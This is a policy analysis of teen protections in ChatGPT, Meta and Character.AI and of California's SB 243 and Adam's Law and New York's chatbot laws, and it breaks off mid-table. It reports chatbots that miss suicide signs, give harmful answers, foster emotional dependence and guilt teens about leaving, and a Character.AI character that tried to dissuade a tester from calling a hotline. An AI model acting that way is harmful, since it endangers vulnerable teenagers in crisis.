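Parents can't read their teenager's conversations or watch what the teenager is doing, and OpenAI's support staff won't supply a transcript even after an alert. This protects a teenager who wants to ask an embarrassing question, but it also means a parent who gets no alert knows almost nothing about how the child uses ChatGPT.

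Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, ChatGPT notifies the parent, who can no longer control the settings or receive alerts. Quiet hours therefore depend on how reluctant the teenager is to discuss the unlinking with the parent. Age-based restrictions should stay in place because they don't depend on the link.

The link also ends when ChatGPT classifies the user as having turned 18. ChatGPT notifies both the parent and the teenager. If it misclassifies a 16-year-old, the teenager loses both the teenage restrictions and the parental controls. The parent can send a new invitation, but the teenager can ignore it.

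### What ChatGPT for Teens adds

When OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, it recommended linking parent and teen accounts as the most effective way to apply stronger content limits for a teenager. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began rolling out on 18 August 2026, applies those limits automatically to users aged 13 to 17. It is a mode of the ordinary app and covers free and paid personal plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Teenagers whose parents don't know about the controls now get most of the protection, as long as OpenAI identifies their age correctly.

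Some of its parts are features of the product, while others are rules that the model has to follow:

| Part | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic placement | A stated, verified or predicted age under 18 turns the mode on | Product feature |
| Study hours | New chats start in study mode at times the teenager or parent chooses | Product feature |
| Study mode | ChatGPT gives hints and questions before answers | Mostly model behaviour |
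| Homework reminders | ChatGPT suggests study mode when a teenager seems to want a shortcut | Both |
| Image caution | A notice before some uploads suggests checking for private information | Product feature |
| Break reminders and AI labels | The app displays them | Product feature |
| Limits on graphic, sexual and violent content | Training restricts the replies, and a separate layer limits what teenagers see | Both |
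| Ban on romantic language | The model must not use it, encourage dependence or imply that it has feelings | Model instruction |

Study hours don't block anything, so a teenager can still use ChatGPT for things other than studying. The image caution is also mild. OpenAI illustrates it with a photo of handwritten maths notes, which suggests it will often appear when nothing is wrong.

The ban on romantic language comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes earlier rules that required the model to take extra care with subjects such as romantic role-play, self-harm, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The 2026 version goes further because a chatbot that refuses to play a boyfriend can still tell a teenager that it misses her. If the model follows the rules, it won't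 produce the expressions of hurt that made some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study feel guilty about leaving.

The ban on romantic language works only if the model obeys it, whereas quiet hours would still work even if the model wrote something terrible. Parents also can't strengthen the ban. The settings page lets them switch the sensitive-content filter off, but it has no stricter level.

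### What other companies allow

| Company | What teenagers can use | What it closes to them | What parents can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | Romantic and sexual role-play, among other content | Alerts about serious concerns |
| Meta | The Meta AI assistant | AI characters | Up to ten topics from the past week |
| Character.AI | Stories, videos and streams | Open-ended chat | Reports on activity and time spent |
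| Anthropic | Nothing on Claude's consumer plans | The whole service | Nothing, as there are no teenage accounts |

Character.AI explained its restriction by citing questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly," according to Futurism's *Scratch That*. Its own controls had been far from perfect. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls finding many characters devoted to suicide on the platform, which the company called safe for users aged 13 and over. One character tried to talk a tester out of contacting a hotline.

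Character.ai launched Stories, a guided fiction format, on the day it closed open-ended chat to minors. According to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*, the user picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and then chooses between branches of the plot. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, says minors can also make videos and streams with characters.

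The company's bankruptcy makes the future of these rules uncertain. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that Disney is bidding $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without user data. The app, the accounts and the stored chats form a separate package with an opening bid of $10 million, and that bid depends on a court allowing the chats to be transferred without users being asked again. The restriction on minors doesn't settle what happens to those chats, which could include years of teenagers' conversations from before it took effect.

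Meta announced in January 2026 that it would close its AI characters to teenagers worldwide until a revised version was ready. The rule covers users who gave a teenage birth date and those whom Meta's age detection flags, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. The characters were still closed when Meta published its current guidance for parents in 2026. Teenagers can still use the Meta AI assistant, which is supposed to avoid discussing suicide, eating disorders or romance with them and to point to help where appropriate. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those for chatbots, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reported.

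Parents who supervise a teenager's account can see the general topics of recent conversations but not the messages, and the teenager sees the same list. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that "Health and Well-being" covers both physical health and substance use, so a parent who sees that label can't tell whether the child asked about a sprained ankle or drugs. Meta gives parents more routine information than OpenAI does, but less help in telling when something is wrong.

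Google has adopted child safety features too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) describes such measures at Google and OpenAI as largely voluntary commitments that the companies could quietly drop. Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18, the strictest stated policy of the group.

### How many families use the controls

Without figures from OpenAI on linked accounts, the best guide is experience with social media. Torney and Radesky say parental controls there don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If the same is true of ChatGPT, default protections matter much more than optional settings. OpenAI's move from optional limits in 2025 to automatic ones in 2026 would then have protected more teenagers than any new parental control could.

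Quiet hours and alerts still work only when a parent is linked to the teenager's account. The most informative figure to publish about them would therefore be the share of teenage accounts with a linked parent, followed by the share of those parents who have ever changed a setting.

### Tests inside ChatGPT

Two organizations tested the earlier controls. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall in October. The next month, the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teenage account and found weaknesses in age checks, slow enforcement of settings, exposure to risky content and purchases within chats, as TechRepublic reported. OpenAI has since joined the institute.

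The newer version, ChatGPT for Teens, has not done better. Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. It found that in conversations about suicide, disordered eating and impaired reality, ChatGPT "failed to reliably recommend" a hotline or professional to teenagers in crisis, as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, tested the free version of ChatGPT the same month. Its researchers set up four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. They used each account to ask the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. According to Brinsa, the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. When the first answer was safe, they kept pressing for up to 20 minutes,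 which raised the total to 98, or 82%.

The researchers chose hard questions and kept pushing, so neither percentage is an estimate of what an ordinary teenager will see. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group doesn't apply the method consistently across AI products. The 41% is still troubling because the researchers didn't have to persist to get it.

Alerts to parents were just as inconsistent. The British and Irish parents got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents got no alert, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. None of the four got an alert about the questions on eating disorders. Common Sense Media's testers received an alert about disordered eating on a paid account, but they reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of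 sensitive history. The quick British and Irish alerts don't easily fit that pattern. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail.

OpenAI's own scores look much better, partly because they measure something else. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the models it released that August, includes the company's first tests against rules for under-18s. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the product's other safeguards, on difficult examples drawn from real use.

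| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Graphic violence | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

These tests appear to count a reply as safe if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids. A sympathetic reply that never mentions a hotline could pass, but Common Sense Media would count it as a failure. That would explain how a model can score 98.7% on self-harm while the product that uses it is rated "unacceptable".

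The gains are also uncertain. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models, even though the eating-disorder score rose by 17 points. A rise that large would normally be statistically significant with more than about 50 test cases per model, so the test may be very small.

In longer simulated conversations, which weren't specific to teenagers, the August model did worse on self-harm than its predecessor, with 90.1% of its messages following the rules compared with 96.7%. OpenAI saw no such decline in live experiments. It has since replaced these models in ChatGPT.

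### SAFE-Teen: what instructions can and can't fix

*SAFE-Teen*, published in November 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how chatbots treat teenagers. The researchers tested models through developer interfaces, so the results describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT for Teens or any other product for teenagers. Half of the conversations had no added instructions. In the other half, a prompt based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the model to avoid romance and dependence, encourage support from trusted people, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help.

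Twelve clinicians contributed to the design, which started from 106 scenarios. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot made a suggestion, such as telling a parent, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it twice, once with the teenager agreeing and once declining, to compare the two reactions. Another model graded each conversation against 22 safety criteria.

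| Failure | Without the teenage prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| No proper response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| No proper response to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The prompt worked well at preventing behavior that could be clearly prohibited, such as acting like a girlfriend, but it hardly helped the model detect signs of risk. An instruction to put safety first doesn't help if the model fails to recognize that a vague remark is about suicide. Common Sense Media found a similar weakness in the real teenage product, so the result is less likely to be just an artifact of simulation.

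Replies often failed even when the model had identified the risk. The researchers could read the saved reasoning of nine models. When the reasoning identified a risk but didn't include every step the criterion required, 58% of replies failed, not much better than the 66% when it missed the risk. When it included every required step, 14% failed. Models that skipped a step on purpose nearly always did so because the teenager had already refused help.

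A teenager's refusal of help also raised the failure rate on emotional dependence, by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it. The prompt seems to keep a chatbot from offering itself as a substitute when a teenager refuses help from everyone else.

The overall failure rates are higher than they would be for a typical conversation, because a model failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. In individual versions where the teenager accepted or declined help, the failure rate was 20% to 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it. Many replies on emotional dependence improved only from failing to partly adequate. The automated grader mostly agreed with clinicians about which criteria applied. Their agreement on whether replies passed was moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect) and was checked on only 58 judgments.

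Failure rates varied widely between models. Without the prompt, they ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company's choice of model can therefore affect failure rates more than whether it writes special rules for teenagers.

### Exclude, restrict or let parents decide

Fairplay argues that ChatGPT should not target minors until it is proven safe for them. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) similarly concluded that nobody under 18 should use companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. But Torney and Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media in 2026, called separate versions for minors the right direction for general assistants.

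OpenAI argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would be like keeping an earlier generation off the internet. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done. This is a good argument against a total ban, but it is little help in judging risk, because the same teenagers may also ask about suicide.

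Teenagers also lose something when companion apps exclude them. A research team read 2,236 posts that 13- to 17-year-olds wrote in Character.AI's official online community before the restriction. In Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, the researchers describe teenagers who wrote long sagas, invented troupes of characters or asked a favourite fictional hero for comfort during their period. Of the teenagers in the study, 59% had made their own characters. People who join a fan community are more likely than most to enjoy the product, so the posts can't show how the benefits compare with the harms. But they show that many of these teenagers used the app for more than companionship, and Stories preserves only some of those uses.

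Excluded teenagers may also move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the popularity of romantic role-play apps as a sign that this could happen. No published study seems to have tracked where Character.AI's minors went, so both those who expect this shift and those who doubt it are guessing.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues for parental controls and opposes legal time limits and bans on chatbots for all minors. Because families want different things and children have different needs, Ambrose argues, companies should offer time limits, privacy settings and filters that parents can easily find and use. This is a reasonable account of what controls can add, but they fail as the main protection if most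 parents never turn them on.

A restricted version needs no action from parents, but they have to trust the company. The October tests support an objection that Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, made when ChatGPT for Teens launched. She said nobody could hold OpenAI to its word if it policed itself, according to *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026).

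The best policy probably differs by product. The case for excluding teenagers from companion apps is strong, because attachment to a character is much of what the company sells, and removing it leaves something like Stories. A general assistant has large benefits that don't depend on attachment, and SAFE-Teen suggests that clear rules can greatly reduce emotional dependence. Those two points favour a restricted version by default, with parents able to add limits, but they don't support relying on that version in a crisis. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) concluded that chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude could not safely handle teenagers' mental health conditions, and newer results on missed warning signs give little reason to relax that judgment.

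### Teenagers without a safe parent

The choice between these positions matters most for teenagers whose parents are absent, uninterested or dangerous. If protection depends on parents, a boy in foster care whose guardian never links an account gets none. Automatic restrictions would still apply to him, but nobody would get an alert if he were in danger.

Linking a girl's account to her father's can put her at risk if he is abusive. He can't read her conversations, but he can block ChatGPT at night, when she may be most likely to look for help. Meta's list of topics might show him "Relationships", a category that includes families and relationship struggles, the same week she first asks whether what happens at home is normal.

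OpenAI's instructions for linking accounts don't include a step where the adult proves they are the parent. This could help the girl, who might link to an aunt she trusts, but it could also let a controlling older boyfriend pose as a guardian. Letting teenagers unlink without immediately notifying the parent would make the girl safer but weaken the controls for other families. Delaying the notice by a few days might be a tolerable compromise.

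Excluding her would end her father's control over the account, but it would also take away a private place for her to ask questions. Whether that place is worth keeping depends on the answers she gets there. SAFE-Teen's criteria treat unsafe or unavailable adults as a real constraint and include whether the chatbot suggests a route to protection that the teenager could actually use. Telling her to talk to her parents would not meet that criterion.

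## California's two companion-chatbot laws

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots. Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and mainly requires notices and a plan for suicidal users. Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine, adds a much longer list of duties towards children. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and from July 2027 it will require time limits for children by default.

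### Which chatbots count

Both laws use the same definition of a companion chatbot, based on its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship. The definition, as given in the text of SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and smart speakers that don't form relationships with users.

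The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company markets it. Eichen and Leong therefore expect it to cover some general assistants, and *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1119, names ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. OpenAI would struggle to argue that people use ChatGPT only for productivity, since its own figures include users who rely on it emotionally. Smaller products, such as a maths tutor that remembers its pupils and asks about their day, are harder to classify.

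### What SB 243 requires

An operator has these duties towards all users:

- It must display a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was.
- It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Without a protocol, it can't let the chatbot talk to anyone.
- It must publish details of the protocol on its website.
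- It must disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI. At least every three hours during continuing use, it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written sexual role-play that never tells the minor to do anything could fall outside this rule.

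From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report must describe the operator's protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. That number will be hard to interpret because false positives may outnumber real cases. It would also fall if an operator raised its threshold for referrals, even if users were in just as much danger. Operators don't have to report how many cases they missed or how many people used the crisis line.

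SB 243 also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

SB 243 sets no fines, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. California's 2018 law on disclosing bots gave individuals no right to sue, according to National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026).

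### Why "knows" matters

The extra protections for minors in SB 243 apply only if the operator "knows" the user is a minor. A company that never asks for a birth date can therefore have fewer duties than one that checks carefully. The law doesn't define "knows," so it is unclear whether the protections apply when an age-prediction model gives an account a 70% chance of belonging to a minor.

Another bill, SB 300, would have applied these protections when an operator had constructive knowledge, meaning what it reasonably should have known, according to LegiList, a bill-tracking site. An operator couldn't have ignored months of messages about eighth-grade homework, for example. The bill would also have extended the sexual-content rule to any sexually explicit material. It stalled on 30 August 2026, when the Assembly moved it to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

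Adam's Law instead requires an operator either to establish each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that chooses the second option can't lift the default limits for a user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. Few operators of general assistants are likely to choose it, because an adult programmer would be cut off after two hours unless she proved her age.

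Operators can also exclude minors. They must then determine users' ages and explain on their websites how they do it, but they avoid nearly all of the law's other duties, including the audits. Exclusion is therefore the cheapest way to comply for a company that earns little from teenagers.

### The new defaults for children

The text of Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires four default settings for users under 18:

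- The chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- The child can spend no more than two hours a day on all the operator's chatbots combined.

Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. Operators must also let parents block the chatbot completely for a child under 16. They have to promote the controls, for example through reminders and tutorials, because few parents might use them otherwise. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

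The memory rule has some sensible exceptions. It doesn't cover information needed to keep the child safe, so OpenAI could probably keep using safety summaries. Users aged 16 and 17 can reopen old conversations if the operator doesn't use them to build lasting profiles. The law also appears to allow memory by default for these users if the operator has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the chatbot's safety measures. OpenAI has acknowledged that safety measures can weaken in long conversations.

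OpenAI will have to change ChatGPT's settings for teenagers, which leave memory on in most regions and include no daily limit. It may also have to stop using teenagers' chats to improve its models by default. Adam's Law limits the use of children's personal information mainly to providing the service they asked for, protecting safety and complying with the law. OpenAI could argue that improving its models is part of maintaining the service, but that would stretch the wording.

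The defaults will be hardest on teenagers who have no parent to link to. A 17-year-old in foster care whose guardian ignores the invitation can't get a third hour of chatbot use to work on an essay. An emancipated minor, whom a court has released from parental control, seems to be subject to the limits too, because the law doesn't count anyone as their parent for this purpose.

Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot, when talking to a child, from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules apply mainly to the model's replies.

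### Notifying a parent or offering a crisis line

If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, unless this could put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child it is doing so. Or it can give the child streamlined access to 988 or another crisis line.

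*A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the law's lead author, lists notice to a parent among the requirements when there is such a threat. But the law's text allows an operator to provide only a crisis-line button. An earlier version required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the child was at substantial risk of harm.

This flexibility protects children with dangerous parents, as does the exception for notices that could cause serious harm. But the flexibility also lets an operator comply by offering something many suicidal people won't use. The law would be stronger if it required a second step when a child ignores the button, such as contacting an adult the child chose in advance.

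The duty to notify is stronger once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The operator must then tell a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records would be useful in a lawsuit.

### Risk assessments, audits and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows child users must assess how the chatbot could harm them and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. Because companies replace their models every few months, an operator could have to do several assessments a year, though one assessment can cover similar chatbots.

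An outside auditor must check whether the operator complies with the law. The first audit is due by January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later. Audits are then due every two years, and also before the operator releases a modified version that its own assessment shows is riskier for children. The attorney general and the public get summaries, and the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. The law contains two versions of the audit rules. If a separate bill, AB 1405, isn't in force by January 2027, the version that applies will include detailed rules on auditors' independence and require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

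Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption spares small companies a heavy cost, but it probably also covers most specialist companion apps, including some that performed far worse than general assistants in tests by Liao and colleagues.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently failed to apply the time limits to 10,000 children could face a penalty of up to $50 million. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, safeguards, defaults, AI notices and prohibited behaviour, but only if the child suffers actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* points out that the law leaves courts to define that phrase.

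| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027, but most duties start in July 2027 |
| Whom it protects | All users, with extra duties for known minors until the end of 2026 | Children |
| Age checks | None required | Establish age or protect everyone |
| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Reminders at no fixed interval, plus limits of one hour per session and two hours per day |
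| Memory and push notifications | No rule | Off by default, with exceptions for memory |
| Suicide risk | Protocol and crisis referral | Referral, plus notice to a parent or direct access to a crisis line for imminent threats |
| Outside checks | Annual reports from July 2027 | Audits from 2029 |
| Private suits | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual losses, with no minimum payment |
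| Public penalties | None in the law itself | Up to $15,000 per child |

### A six-month gap

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three extra duties for known minors. It sets no later date for the deletion, which therefore takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* gives the same two dates and confirms that the law removes the old duties.

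Suppose a 15-year-old chats for four hours without a pause, and her parents haven't changed any settings:

| Date | What the two laws require |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A break reminder after three hours, if the operator knows she is a minor |
| March 2027 | No break reminder and no time limit |
| August 2027 | The session ends after one hour, and she gets two hours in total that day |

For those six months, neither law will specifically require operators to tell minors they are talking to AI or to prevent sexually explicit output. The suicide protocol and the notice for users who could mistake the chatbot for a human will still be required, and other laws will still apply. Companies can also keep their existing protections, and the larger ones probably will.

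The timing is especially awkward because California's age signal also starts on 1 January. An operator that receives the signal will legally know which users are minors, but its duties towards known minors end the same day. The new duty to establish users' ages also starts then, but the protections that depend on age don't apply until July.

The gap looks like a drafting accident. The trade group TechNet had complained that SB 243's reminders and the new bill's notices covered "identical ground with different standards", and the Assembly committee suggested aligning the two laws. Legislators removed the overlap by deleting the old duties, but they didn't delay the deletion until the new duties began. They could fix this with a short urgency bill.

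### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

In 2025, legislators also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in erotic conversations. Newsom vetoed it that October. In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), he called such behaviour "abhorrent" but warned that the bill could unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots. He wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely and promised to work on another bill.

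Newsom's reading of AB 1064 was reasonable. Even the best model in the SAFE-Teen tests sometimes failed, so a company could hardly promise that harmful replies weren't foreseeable. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures", which a company can take even if its model sometimes fails. But the new law also lets operators avoid most duties by excluding minors, so it could still lead some companies to exclude them, the outcome Newsom wanted to prevent.

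Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on chatbot safety. Child-safety and civil society groups objected to its contents and the process, and one of them, Children Now, said the measure had "numerous loopholes". OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119. The Senate passed the final bill 39 to 0, and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4.

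OpenAI wasn't on the Assembly committee's list of supporters in July, but it publicly backed the bill the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The company is still fighting the Raine family's lawsuit. OpenAI already had age prediction, parental controls and crisis referrals, so the law may cost it less than it costs competitors that have to build all three. Its support may still be sincere, but this is a reason not to treat it as proof that the law is demanding.

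### What business groups opposed

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. It argued that companies couldn't apply a standard such as severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. It also objected to annual audits and risk assessments, punitive damages, and a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies.

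The opponents won several changes. Legislators replaced annual risk assessments with assessments before each major release, made audits less frequent, delayed audits for smaller companies and dropped punitive damages. They also narrowed the ban on sycophancy to a ban on disproportionate praise, but kept the "reasonable child" standard. Supporters of a stricter law won changes too. The final version bans simulated romance and turns off push notifications all day instead of only during certain hours.

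TechNet also argued it was too early for a second law, since there was "no empirical record" of how well SB 243 worked. That was true in July 2026, when SB 243 had been in force for only six months. But the first annual reports aren't due until 2027 and won't measure whether users are safer, so waiting for them would have added little evidence of how well the law worked. The sponsors thought companies had already had enough time. In April, Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026) quoted the bill's co-author Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying that "not a single one has been held accountable" for its failures.

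TechNet's objection to fixed time limits is stronger. The same two-hour limit applies to a companion app and to a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork, although the risks are very different. The sponsors answered that parents can change the limit. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, added that strict defaults help parents who can't keep up with every new control. These answers work for families with linked accounts. For other teenagers, the law could have exempted a study mode that refuses personal conversation, which would have protected them without limiting homework.

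### Privacy and free speech

Digital-rights groups have objected mainly to age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the age signal that Adam's Law relies on. Oakland Privacy supported the bill on condition that legislators make several changes, including protecting all users instead of only children. That change would have made age checks largely unnecessary, but it would also have applied the time limits to adults unless legislators rewrote those limits.

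The Senate committee replied that the bill doesn't make operators guess who is a child, because they can protect everyone instead. This is a weak answer for a general assistant, since operators that don't check ages would have to limit how much every adult can use it.

CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that critics also called the wider package of 13 child-safety laws Newsom signed that day a "First Amendment nightmare". Newsom replied that the laws target product features. His description fits the limits on push notifications and session length better than the rules on flattery and romantic language, which directly regulate what the chatbot writes.

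The Assembly committee's staff argued that the First Amendment protects people and that a chatbot generating text by itself has no speech rights. They cited the Florida case over Sewell Setzer's death, where the judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence before the parties settled. But Cass Sunstein, the law professor they relied on most, also warns that restricting AI can violate the rights of humans. For example, a teenager cut off halfway through a conversation about an election loses information she is entitled to look for. The state's interest in protecting children may well justify the restriction, but neither the Florida ruling nor the Senate committee's analysis, which focused on notices and advertising, settles the question.

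### What operators have done so far

The most visible result of SB 243 should be the suicide protocols on operators' websites, such as Anthropic's for Claude. The law doesn't require operators to disclose error rates, so readers can't tell how often chatbots follow these protocols.

The Assembly committee lists other measures that companies took in response to lawsuits and public concern. Snap blocked drug-related keywords and let parents restrict its chatbot, My AI. xAI gave Grok a children's mode with a PIN to stop children from turning off the filters. Some of these steps came before SB 243, so it is hard to tell how much the law changed.

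There seems to be no public record of a court awarding damages under SB 243, and the law sets no fines. The deaths of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams all happened before it took effect. In August 2026, the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a lawsuit against Character.AI over harm to young users, but its description of the complaint focuses on injuries such as addiction and self-harm rather than missing notices. Families with such serious claims have more to gain from ordinary product liability than from SB 243's $1,000 per violation.

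Regulators or researchers could check compliance without waiting for a lawsuit. They could open test accounts in California, express suicidal thoughts and record whether each app displayed a referral. Liao and colleagues' tests of companion apps would be a good model.

### Which duties rest on evidence

The evidence best supports the duties that restrict how a chatbot responds to a child's attachment. The SAFE-Teen results suggest that companies can greatly reduce emotional dependence with clear instructions, and De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment supports the ban on discouraging breaks.

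The time limits have weaker support, since no study seems to show that harm from chatbots begins after one hour in a session or two hours in a day. They are a cautious guess, and California could improve them by requiring large operators to test different limits and publish the effects on sleep, distress and use of other apps.

Crisis referrals are easy enough to provide that they are justified even if few people call. The case for routine notices that a chatbot isn't human is weaker. Turning off memory could prevent a chatbot from building on months of unhealthy conversation, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes teenagers safer.

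Adam's Law does least about the failure that matters most in a crisis, which is not recognizing that someone is at risk. Its strongest duties begin when the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, so they don't begin if the service misses a veiled hint. The audits could help if auditors test detection with realistic conversations instead of only checking that a written protocol exists. The law requires auditors to describe the tests behind an operator's safety measures, but it sets no minimum detection rate.

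## New York, other states and other countries

New York regulated companion chatbots slightly earlier than California did. Its first law took effect in November 2025 and, like California's SB 243, mainly requires notices and a plan for responding to suicidal users. A much stricter law, S9051B, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars a dozen chatbot features for minors, most of which concern what the chatbot says.

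### New York's 2025 law

New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users of any age that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they needn't do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. SB 243 requires a notice for adults only if they might otherwise be misled, while New York requires one even for users who know they aren't talking to a human. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break.

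New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also forbids operators from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service such as 988.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, reproduced by Public.Law, defines an AI companion fairly narrowly. The system must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt. OpenAI could therefore argue that ChatGPT is exempt because of how the company markets it, but that argument would be much weaker in California.

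New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025) lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 per day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that broke the law for a full year would owe at most about $5.5 million, however many people used its chatbot.

### What S9051B bars

S9051B applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes general assistants as well as companion apps. S9051B exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't respond on other topics, so a maths tutor that will also discuss a break-up is covered.

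New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists these features:

| Barred with minors | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|
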